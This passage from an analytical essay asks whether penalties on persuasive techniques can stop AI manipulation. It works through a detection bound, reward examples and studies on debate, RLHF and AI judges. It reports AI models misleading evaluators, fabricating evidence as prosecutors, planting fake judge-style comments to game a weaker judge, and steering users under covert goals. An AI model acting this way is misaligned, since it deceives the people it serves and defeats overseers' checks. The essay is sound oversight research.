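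Psychologists generally find that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, so how long the effects lasted offers a hint about how people were persuaded. When the researchers surveyed people again, typically about ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI's effect shrank proportionally no more than the human persuaders' did, which counts slightly against the idea that people had accepted the AI's claims thoughtlessly. But the comparison is weak because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

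If people come to believe something false by reasoning normally from bad evidence, better evidence should change their minds again. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, people who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory later learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This fits the idea that they were following the evidence, though they may also have been responding to another large volume of claims, or to learning that the first AI had deceived them.

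Even if the defender is right that people judge a case partly by how many claims support it, this is often good reasoning. The doctor in the earlier example should be 70% confident after one favourable trial and 97% confident after four, provided she has heard about all the trials. Likewise, a jury should be more confident when five independent witnesses identify the same man than when one does.

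If an argument is manipulative because people respond to the amount of evidence in it, then a scientist who summarises fifty vaccine trials is manipulating her readers, and so is an AI that uses a long list of facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. The criterion would cover persuasion by evidence, which it was supposed to distinguish from manipulation.

Trust raises the same problem. Charles assumed that Daphne would tell him if she knew that the shop was closed, and the doctor assumed that the company would mention its unfavourable trials. People make these assumptions quickly and are usually right, so we could call them heuristics, but anyone who learns from other people has to assume something about how they chose what to say. Even a doctor who has read all ten trials assumes that the company is not hiding an eleventh. If relying on this kind of trust counts as exploiting a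 bias, then every honest teacher exploits a bias too.

The defender could narrow the reply and object only when the number of claims is a poor guide to the strength of the case, such as when claims are false, one-sided or repeat one another. If four newspapers report the same favourable trial, the doctor should still be only 70% confident that the drug works, and a salesman who presents the reports as four separate findings is misleading her.

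The narrower reply classifies these cases correctly. But to apply it, an overseer must first find out whether the claims are true, whether they are independent, and what the speaker has left out. The definition that counts only misleading heuristics as biases has the same problem.

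## What would a penalty on persuasive techniques do to an AI's explanations?

Penalising an AI for using persuasive techniques, such as stories, repetition and vivid detail, can push it from a good explanation to a misleading one. An overseer who cannot check whether an answer is true might use such a penalty to train the AI not to manipulate, but there is a mathematical limit on how well any test that looks only at techniques can detect manipulation.

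### The most that a test of techniques can do

Call the combination of techniques in a message its profile. If the overseer looks only for stories and repetition, there are four possible profiles. Suppose they occur this often:

| Profile | Manipulative messages | Good explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30% | −20 |
| Repetition only | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Story only | 20% | 25% | −5 |
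| Both | 60% | 35% | +25 |

The total variation distance measures how much the two kinds of message differ. To find it, take the group of profiles that is most over-represented among manipulative messages, and subtract its share of good messages from its share of manipulative ones. Here that group is "both", so the distance is 25 percentage points, or 0.25. If *M*(*t*) and *G*(*t*) are the shares of manipulative and good messages with profile *t*, the formula is

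TV = ½ Σ |*M*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)|,

where the sum runs over all the profiles. The gaps in the table, ignoring their signs, add up to 50 points, and half of that is again 25. The distance is 0 if manipulators and good explainers use techniques in exactly the same way, and 1 if they never share a profile.

The detection rate of a test is the share of manipulative messages that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good ones. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate can never exceed the total variation distance. To see why, let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the test flags a message with profile *t*. A test that sees only techniques has to use the same probability for every message with that profile, whether it is manipulative or not. So

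detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ *M*(*t*)*f*(*t*) − Σ *G*(*t*)*f*(*t*) = Σ [*M*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)]*f*(*t*).

Flagging a profile that is more common in manipulative messages raises this total, and flagging one that is more common in good messages lowers it. The best possible test therefore always flags the first kind and never the second, so its total is the sum of the positive gaps. Each column of shares adds up to 100%, so the positive and negative gaps are equal in total size. This makes the best test's total equal to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the gaps, ignoring their signs.

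In the example, the best test flags only messages that use both techniques. It flags 60% of the manipulative messages and 35% of the good ones, a difference of 25 points. A test that flags every message that tells a story flags 80% of the manipulative messages and 60% of the good ones, a difference of 20 points.

A more intelligent judge can't beat this limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the judge decides. A longer list of techniques can raise the limit, as adding repetition to stories raised it from 0.20 to 0.25. But if the overseer adds "gives a figure that doesn't answer the patient's question" to the list, her test no longer looks only at techniques. If a manipulator copies the habits of good explainers, the distance falls to zero and the test can do no better than flagging messages at random.

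### What a flag is worth

Suppose the overseer looks only for stories, which appear in 80% of manipulative messages and 60% of good explanations, and that 5% of all messages are manipulative. Among 1,000 messages she would find:

| | Manipulative | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 40 | 570 | 610 |
| No story | 10 | 380 | 390 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

By Bayes' theorem,

P(manipulative | story) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 6.6%.

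The test catches 80% of the manipulative messages, but an overseer who investigated the flagged messages would find only one manipulative message in every 15 (about 7%), compared with one in 20 if she picked messages at random. For half the flags to be right while the test still caught 80%, it could wrongly flag at most 40 of the 950 good messages, or about 4%. By the limit above, that would require a total variation distance of at least 0.76.

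A test of techniques can be useful even when the limit is low. If a fifth of manipulative messages contained a threat and no good explanation did, a test for threats would miss four-fifths of the manipulation, but an overseer could trust its flags because none would be false alarms.

### How a penalty can favour a misleading answer

An overseer who investigates a flagged answer can clear it if it is honest, but a penalty in training takes effect without any investigation. Suppose an AI's reward is the approval its answer receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a penalty if the answer is vivid. A patient asks about her positive screening result, and the AI can give four kinds of answer. One is full of facts but misleading, because it describes the test's accuracy at length and leaves her thinking that she is probably ill.

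| Answer | Approval | Reward with a penalty of 0.05 | Reward with a penalty of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vivid and true | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Vivid and false | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Dense and misleading | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Without a penalty, the vivid true answer gets the highest reward, 0.75. A penalty of size λ lowers this to 0.75 − λ, so any penalty above 0.10 makes the dense misleading answer, at 0.65, the most rewarding. The plain true answer never gets the highest reward, because the dense misleading one always gets 0.25 more. The penalty does lower the reward for the vivid false answer, but that answer didn't have the highest reward without a penalty, and the vivid true answer loses the same amount.

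Training does not usually make an AI give only its most rewarding answer. Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer is then proportional to

*p* × e^(*R*/*β*),

where *p* is its probability before training, *R* is its reward, and a larger *β* holds the model closer to where it started. If the four answers begin equally likely and *β* is 0.1, training produces these shares:

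| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 2% | 5% |
| Vivid and true | 50% | 22% |
| Vivid and false | 30% | 13% |
| Dense and misleading | 18% | 60% |

The penalty raises the combined share of false and misleading answers from about half to nearly three-quarters. A developer who counted only vivid falsehoods would think it had worked, because those fall by more than half.

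### When would the penalty help?

This result depends on the approval figures. The most important assumption is that evaluators like the dense misleading answer almost as much as the vivid true one, which is plausible only if they cannot easily check the misleading answer. The second is that vivid truths and vivid falsehoods earn similar approval. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers some support for the second assumption. When people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them of truths and falsehoods equally well. The models had relatively less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to who needed protection, since 45% of the initial answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

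The example also leaves out the option of a true answer packed with facts. If the AI could give one that earned 0.68, any penalty above 0.07 would lead it to choose that answer, and the patient would lose little. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that such answers often exist. They are harder to find when the listener first needs a way to picture the idea, as the student did with the table that pushes back.

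A penalty helps when the unflagged answer with the highest approval is better for the listener than the answer it replaces. Suppose approval is 0.75 for a vivid false answer, 0.65 for a vivid true one, 0.60 for a plain true one and 0.50 for a dense misleading one. A penalty on vividness above 0.15 then moves the AI from the vivid false answer to the plain true one. This could easily happen where a good story sways evaluators but irrelevant figures don't fool them.

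In general, let *v* be the highest approval of any answer the test flags, and *u* the highest of any it doesn't flag. If *v* is larger, the AI switches to an unflagged answer when λ exceeds *v* − *u*. Both numbers measure evaluators' approval, so the overseer can predict when the AI will switch without knowing which answers are true, but she cannot tell whether the switch is an improvement.

### A penalty tested on AI prosecutors

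Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a penalty on persuasive tactics. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A larger model played the juror, and the prosecutor earned more reward the more it raised the juror's estimated probability of conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check whether the prosecutor had made things up.

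Without a penalty, training made the prosecutors more persuasive and less honest. Before training, one model raised a juror's probability of convicting from 10% to 59%. After training, it raised it from 10% to 96%. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy a prosecutor used. This cut the average number of forbidden strategies by 57% in one model and 55% in another. Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortions, such as misrepresenting the evidence, were harder to remove. Training also improved the models' persuasiveness less than it did without the penalty.

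The penalty Wei and colleagues used was not for exploiting biases. They allowed 31 of the 42 strategies on their list, including storytelling, framing, anchoring, time pressure and even playing to confirmation bias. The 11 they forbade included false information, false promises and threats. A test for exploiting biases would have flagged many of the strategies they allowed. The experiment also did not reproduce the switch in the invented case, since the penalty covered distortions too, and distortions fell. It does suggest that a penalty removes conspicuous pressure more readily than it removes misleading claims, even when a judge has the evidence available.

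The penalty worked better when the prosecutors had first learned from a stronger model's examples of legitimate persuasion. Use of forbidden strategies then fell by 72% in one model and 61% in the other. In one of the two, persuasive power grew by nearly half, compared with about a quarter without the examples. This fits the earlier point that a penalty does less damage when the AI already knows a dense, true answer it can give instead. However, the juror was an AI, so the experiment cannot show how people would have responded.

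### Does training for approval teach an AI to mislead?

The invented case matters because training for approval may make AIs less truthful, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards that imitate people's ratings. The researchers used it on a small model that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. They then gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them.

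After training, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, by 6 or 9 percentage points depending on the source of the reward, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one source of reward and from 47% to 70% with the other. In a similar experiment on computer programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model had become better at picking out or inventing evidence for wrong answers. In one answer it made up economic statistics, which a penalty on stories would not have covered, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

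In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the reward never saw the stories, so the reward did not depend on whether the AI's answers were correct, and the AI could not learn to give correct ones.

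When Chandna and colleagues repaired one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the model that supplied the reward, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text made a large difference. Even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original result is fragile. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training for approval gives an AI an incentive to mislead people, but question how strongly that incentive operates in ordinary training.

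Later work has found similar problems when an AI trains against a weaker AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answers. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The AI learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The experiment used complete questions, so its result does not share the faults that Chandna and colleagues identified. However, the judge was an AI, and a person would probably be harder to fool this way.

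Kenton and colleagues also required the AI to set out its solutions in short numbered steps. Accuracy reached a lower peak than without this rule and then dropped quickly. They suspect that following the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. A penalty on stories or analogies might similarly divert the AI's capacity to avoiding them.

There is also evidence that training AIs to persuade leads them to put more information in their answers. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made small models more persuasive, partly because they included more information. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate,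 nearly twice the average rate.

### Giving the AI an opponent

An overseer can also try to change what evaluators approve of, for example through debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Each AI has a reason to point out what the other has left out. Suppose that in the invented case, a critic lowers approval of the dense misleading answer from 0.65 to 0.35 and of the vivid false answer from 0.70 to 0.40. The vivid true answer then wins at 0.75, and it still wins with a penalty of 0.20.

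Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by asking judges questions about stories they could not read. The percentages below show how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One AI adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two AIs debating | 88% | 76% |

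The lone adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. When the researchers made the adviser more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate. When they made both debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Greater persuasive skill therefore helped the judges only when an opponent could reply.

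In the main comparison, Khan and colleagues had each AI debater write 16 versions of an argument and chose the one that another model rated most persuasive. They did not train the debaters. The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Without that check, the researchers acknowledge, a debater could have invented a different plot to fit the wrong answer.

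More recent studies have tested debate without giving debaters a text hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single adviser. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weak judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger AI. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the results, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

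Kenton and colleagues then trained an AI through debate, with one copy solving each problem and another criticising the solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic, but avoiding the collapse matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But the critic did not become honest. It learned to find fault with nearly everything, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

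In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. To stop this, they had to penalise objections that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, even when doing so might help the judge.

The word limit was worth its drawbacks in that experiment, since long objections were winning whether or not they were sound. But it did not make the critic truthful. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking, which takes few words.

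## Which tactics can be penalised without harming teaching?

A defender of the bias-exploitation test can drop stories, repetition and framing from the list of penalised tactics and keep only those that honest explainers hardly ever use. An invented deadline is one example, since a teacher doesn't need one to explain why a table pushes up on a book. If a developer penalised only these tactics, manipulators would lose some of their methods, with very little harm to teaching.

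This is a good reply. The limit on tests that look only at techniques does not rule it out, because a tactic that good explainers never use produces no false alarms. Whether to penalise a tactic becomes a question of costs. Let *r* be the share of an AI's answers that are manipulative, *m* the share of those that use the tactic, and *g* the share of good answers that use it. Let *h* be the harm prevented when a manipulative answer has to do without the tactic, and *l* the loss to the reader when a good answer has to do without it. The penalty does more good than harm if

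*r* × *m* × *h* > (1 − *r*) × *g* × *l*.

Suppose that 2% of answers are manipulative, *h* is 5 and *l* is 1. A tactic found in 10% of manipulative answers and no good ones is worth penalising, because the penalty prevents some harm without causing any. Penalising an appeal to fear that appears in 30% of manipulative answers and 15% of good ones would do about five times as much harm as good, since the left side comes to 0.03 and the right side to about 0.15. *h* falls to zero if the manipulator can get the same result with a tactic that isn't on the list.

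### Sorting tactics by their honest uses

Google DeepMind's eight cues are a sensible starting point. Akbulut and colleagues chose them after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The table pairs each cue with an honest message that resembles it.

| Cue | Does the definition require something false or unjustified? | An honest message that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
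| False promises | Yes, the reward must be highly unlikely | "These exercises usually ease the pain within six weeks." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Only in its name | "Stroke treatment works best in the first few hours, so call an ambulance now." |
| Doubt in one's own perception | No | "The two lines look different, but they are the same length." |
| Othering and maligning | Only where it concerns scapegoating | "This company hid its unfavourable trials." |
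| Doubt in one's environment | No | "The website you read sells the cure it recommends." |
| Appeals to fear | Yes, the danger must be exaggerated or invented | "Mixing bleach and ammonia makes a poisonous gas." |
| Appeals to guilt | No | "If you drive after three drinks, you put other people at risk." |
| Pressure to conform | No | "Nine in ten of your neighbours have already paid this tax." |

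False promises have no honest use, but only because the word "false" excludes honest promises, such as those a physiotherapist routinely makes to patients. The definition of false urgency doesn't mention falsehood. It describes pressuring someone by emphasising a limited time or creating a sense of scarcity, and read literally it covers telling a man with a drooping face, a possible sign of a stroke, to call an ambulance. A judge can add the requirement that the urgency be false, but must then know enough about strokes to tell whether it is.

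The worst form of making people doubt their own perception is gaslighting, in which the manipulator tries to make someone distrust her memory of what happened or her grip on reality. Honest explainers have very little need for this, so penalising it would hardly affect teaching. But DeepMind's definition of the broader tactic begins with questioning a person's perspective, which every teacher does when she corrects a misconception. Penalising everything in that definition would discourage refutation texts, which are among the better-supported ways to teach a hard truth.

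The shorter list works best for the few tactics that an overseer can recognise without knowing anything about the subject. If Irving sulks because Tonya prefers her own plan, his sulking is no evidence about which plan is better, whatever the plans are. A chatbot that claims to be hurt when a user disagrees with it is using the same tactic, and a developer could penalise that on any subject.

Appeals to guilt and social norms are harder to penalise without harming teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it. Appeals to the Golden Rule ask people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and the entry doubts that all such appeals are manipulative. A person who has wronged someone may need to feel some guilt to understand what she did. Likewise,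 if someone wrongly believes that everybody cheats on their taxes, telling her the true share of her neighbours who cheat both corrects her and puts pressure on her.

### Warnings that are meant to frighten

Health campaigns often try to frighten people. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* defines a fear appeal as an attempt to arouse fear by stressing what could happen to people who ignore the recommendations. This definition doesn't require exaggeration. Under DeepMind's definition, a frightening message about a real danger is an appeal to fear only if it makes the danger seem worse than it is. An accurate but frightening poster about drink-driving would therefore count as a fear appeal under the first definition but not the second.

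Banning fear appeals would do little harm if honest warnings worked just as well without them, but researchers have disagreed for decades about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and help only in very rare cases. It adds that American institutions are also divided, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces the account of these defensive reactions to 1953 research by Janis and Feshbach, who described people who avoided thinking about the subject, turned against the speaker, or played down the threat.

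A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) largely supports the proponents. Fear appeals on average moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, and worked better when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. But the evidence on behaviour is limited in some fields. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people took the vaccine.

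On this evidence, penalising appeals to fear would probably make some honest warnings less effective. A developer could try to penalise only appeals that arouse fear out of proportion to the danger, the same standard that separates a fair picture on a cigarette packet from an unfair one. But the overseer would then have to know how great the danger is.

### What happened when DeepMind counted the tactics

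Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two fictional investment funds or two fictional health supplements, and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

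The counts in the study's appendix give the share of people who switched to the side that the cards or the AI favoured, among those who started out against it.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to use the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers also measured how often people moved further towards a side they already favoured, whether they would take a step such as signing a petition, and whether they would give up or risk part of their bonus. This made four outcomes for each of three subjects, or 12 comparisons. The two versions of the AI differed significantly in only three of them, two in health and one in finance, and the version told to use the cues had more effect in all three. Results also varied by country, and those from India differed most from the others.

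Another AI counted the cues, but only in the conversations about public policy, the subject on which the researchers had validated it. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to use them and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. Although the instruction more than tripled the share of replies containing cues, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. The cues may have had a small effect that the study missed, but the result suggests that an AI can do most of its persuading without them.

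Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people's beliefs less, while those that maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information tended to change them more. These differences don't establish that the tactics caused more or less change, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. The model selected them, and it may have appealed to fear when someone was resisting.

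An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Of 200 people, half are stubborn and half are open-minded. Whatever the AI does, 10% of the stubborn people and 50% of the open-minded people will change their minds. The AI appeals to fear with 60 of the stubborn people and 20 of the open-minded ones. Of these 80 people, 16 (20%) change their minds, compared with 44 (37%) of the other 120. The appeals to fear seem to backfire, although they had no effect on anyone. Maligning could similarly seem to work when it has no effect, if the model used it mostly with people who already distrusted the group in question. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct these correlations for the number they tested, so some may be due to chance.

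Some of the study's results favour the defender. In a further set of policy conversations, a model played the user, and the researchers added an AI whose only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the AI with a covert goal and 64.5% for the one told to use them. If these rates held elsewhere, and 20 of a model's 1,000 replies came from an AI with a covert goal, the test would flag about four of those and 19 of the honest ones. About one flag in five would be right, far better than the one in 50 an overseer would get right by picking replies at random. But the honest rate would presumably be higher for a doctor's chatbot, because helping someone weigh up a policy seldom calls for a warning.

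On clear examples, DeepMind's AI judge recognised the cues correctly 94.8% of the time. On a second set, which included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives, it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time. Domain experts agreed slightly more with the AI than with laypeople, but not much with either. An overseer who wants to avoid penalising honest warnings needs a judge that is reliable on borderline cases.

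### Other attempts to detect manipulation

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for six "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their intentions. They wrote 660 prompts to provoke these patterns and had three AI judges rate the answers. On average, the judges found the pattern in 48% of conversations. Because the prompts were provocative by design, this figure does not measure how often the patterns would occur in ordinary use.

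The six categories hardly overlap with DeepMind's cues, so a model could do well on one list and badly on the other. The categories are favouring the developer's own products, cultivating a false friendship with the user, flattering the user's existing opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least, at 13%.

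Sneaking is a very good candidate for a penalty. The overseer has the original text, so she can compare the summary with it even if she doesn't know whether either is true. A penalty would also do little harm to teaching, provided it didn't punish every simplification. Favouring the developer's products is less safe to penalise, because Kran and colleagues count any answer that makes the company's model seem better, and sometimes that model is better. Producing harmful content can be dangerous, but someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has not been manipulated.

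*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat window that marks manipulative replies, highlights the phrase at fault, and explains the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve. To identify the tactics, two of the researchers first labelled 100 replies, but they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between their labels and those of a language model that read the same replies was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The team abandoned that method and took the labels from the manipulative AI's own plan, which stated the tactic before each reply.

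A developer with access to a model's plans might be able to do the same, but an outside overseer usually can't. An AI trying to avoid a penalty would also have a reason to keep the tactic out of its plan.

### Checking the claims

Because so much of the sorting depends on the word "false", the test could also check whether the claims are true. A checker can catch a shop that calmly announces a false shortage, and can clear a frightening but accurate message about bleach and ammonia. The best evidence that this helps comes from the experiments on conspiracy theories, where telling the AI to be truthful hindered it mainly when it was promoting the theories.

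The results from DeepMind are less encouraging. The AI with only a covert goal was told not to deceive or invent anything, yet it persuaded 46% of the people who had disagreed with it about a policy, compared with 31% for the cards. The model may not have followed these instructions, so this is only indirect evidence. But every version of the experiment, including the cards, gave people a one-sided selection of information, which could pass a sentence-by-sentence check, as the misleading message about Ruth would.

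The check also fails where it would be most useful. In 1984, a well-read overseer would probably have marked the claim that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers as false, so she would have penalised a true claim and approved the familiar but mistaken explanation.

She could admit that she doesn't know and put such claims in a separate category, but she would then have to decide whether to penalise them. Penalising claims she can't check would teach the AI to tell people only what she could have looked up, but allowing them would let an AI mislead people with false ones.

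Random audits are a partial answer. Suppose a false claim gains the AI 0.05 in approval, and the overseer sends one in 20 of the difficult claims to specialists who can settle them. A penalty above 1 for each falsehood they find makes lying a net loss on average, since a penalty of exactly 1 would cancel the gain (1/20 × 1 = 0.05). This works when establishing the truth takes a lot of work, but not when nobody has established it yet, and it makes matters worse if the specialists share the overseer's mistake.

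### Telling the listener which technique is in use

An honest doctor can usually tell a patient why she chose a story or a figure without weakening its effect, but a swindler's trick often fails once the victim knows about it. An overseer could therefore tell listeners which technique an AI is using and measure how much it still influences them. The overseer can do this without knowing who is right.

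Smith and colleagues tested disclosure labels on 488 people who asked an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money. The AI secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. People moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale without labels, and 3.3 points with labels, which began after the AI's third reply. People who saw the labels also rated the AI as less ethical and its advice as more biased, though about 40% of their messages still showed no resistance.

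This is a clear success against a manipulative adviser. However, besides naming the technique, the labels warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, explained how the tactic might be working on the reader, and named a hidden motive. Anyone who learns that an adviser has a hidden motive should trust him less, whatever techniques he uses. We cannot tell from the experiment which part of the disclosure produced this result.

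It also had no group that received honest advice. If the same labels also cut the influence of a good doctor's advice by four-fifths, disclosure would protect people from bad advice only by making them ignore advice in general, and the overseer could not use the size of the drop to tell a good adviser from a bad one. There is limited evidence on both sides. An AI that admitted it wanted to change conspiracy believers' minds could still do so, but the donors who had the lesson about single victims simply gave less to Rokia.

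An accurate label can still mislead. Suppose an AI tells a patient with chest pain that she could be having a heart attack and should go to hospital at once. If the interface labels this reply as an appeal to fear and urgency, she may stay at home. The label is correct under a loose definition of fear appeals, and an overseer who doesn't know whether the pain is serious can't tell whether to show the label.

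Disclosure can also fail to reveal a fault in the content. A reader who is told that Ruth's case is a story still doesn't know that the next sentence gives the wrong figure. Some influences, like the smell of cookies in a house for sale, still work after people are told about them. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

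### Asking questions that the explanation did not answer

The third addition is for the overseer to test what the listener has understood by asking a new question whose answer was not in the explanation. Such questions helped to tell more useful physics videos from less useful ones, but the classroom evidence doesn't settle whether they can tell manipulative AI answers from honest ones.

The screening test that detects 90% of the ill but also flags 9% of the healthy shows how it might work. After an AI has explained why a positive result means only about a 9% chance of illness when 1% of people have the disease, the overseer asks what it would mean in a clinic where 10% of patients have it. Of 1,000 such patients, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 81 of the 900 who are healthy. The right answer is therefore

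90 / (90 + 81) ≈ 53%.

A reader who mistook the detection rate for her own chance of being ill will say 90%, and one who memorised the right answer to the first question will say 9%. Only a reader who understands why it matters how common the disease is will say about half. It makes no difference to the overseer whether she learned this from a story or a table.

The choice of question matters. If half the patients in the clinic were ill, the right answer would be 450 / (450 + 45), or about 91%, and the reader with the misconception would seem to have understood.

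Some good explanations will fail even a well-chosen question, because a listener may be tired, frightened or bad at arithmetic. An overseer can reduce this problem by comparing several explanations across many listeners. A more serious problem is that people can understand a one-sided case very well. The doctor who heard only about the headache drug's favourable trials could answer any question about how to weigh evidence and still be wrong about the drug.

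The overseer also has to know the answers. If she shares the AI's mistakes, or has learned the subject from the AI, she will mark the listener correct for repeating them. Marking answers for consistency with each other doesn't solve this, because false theories can be consistent. A student who had mastered the old earth-centred astronomy could work out for herself roughly where Mars would appear next month.

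She can do better by asking for predictions that can be checked by observation. If one group of students has learned that heavy balls fall faster and another that they don't, she can drop two balls and see which group is right without knowing any physics. The same method could test an AI's explanation of how a machine fails or how a market behaves, as long as the rival explanations lead to different predictions. The astronomy student would pass a test on Mars's position but fail one on the phases of Venus, which the old theory got wrong and nobody could see before the telescope. For many questions, though, the result comes too late to use in training. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI has given good advice about two cancer treatments may have to wait five years, and even then one patient's outcome is very weak evidence.
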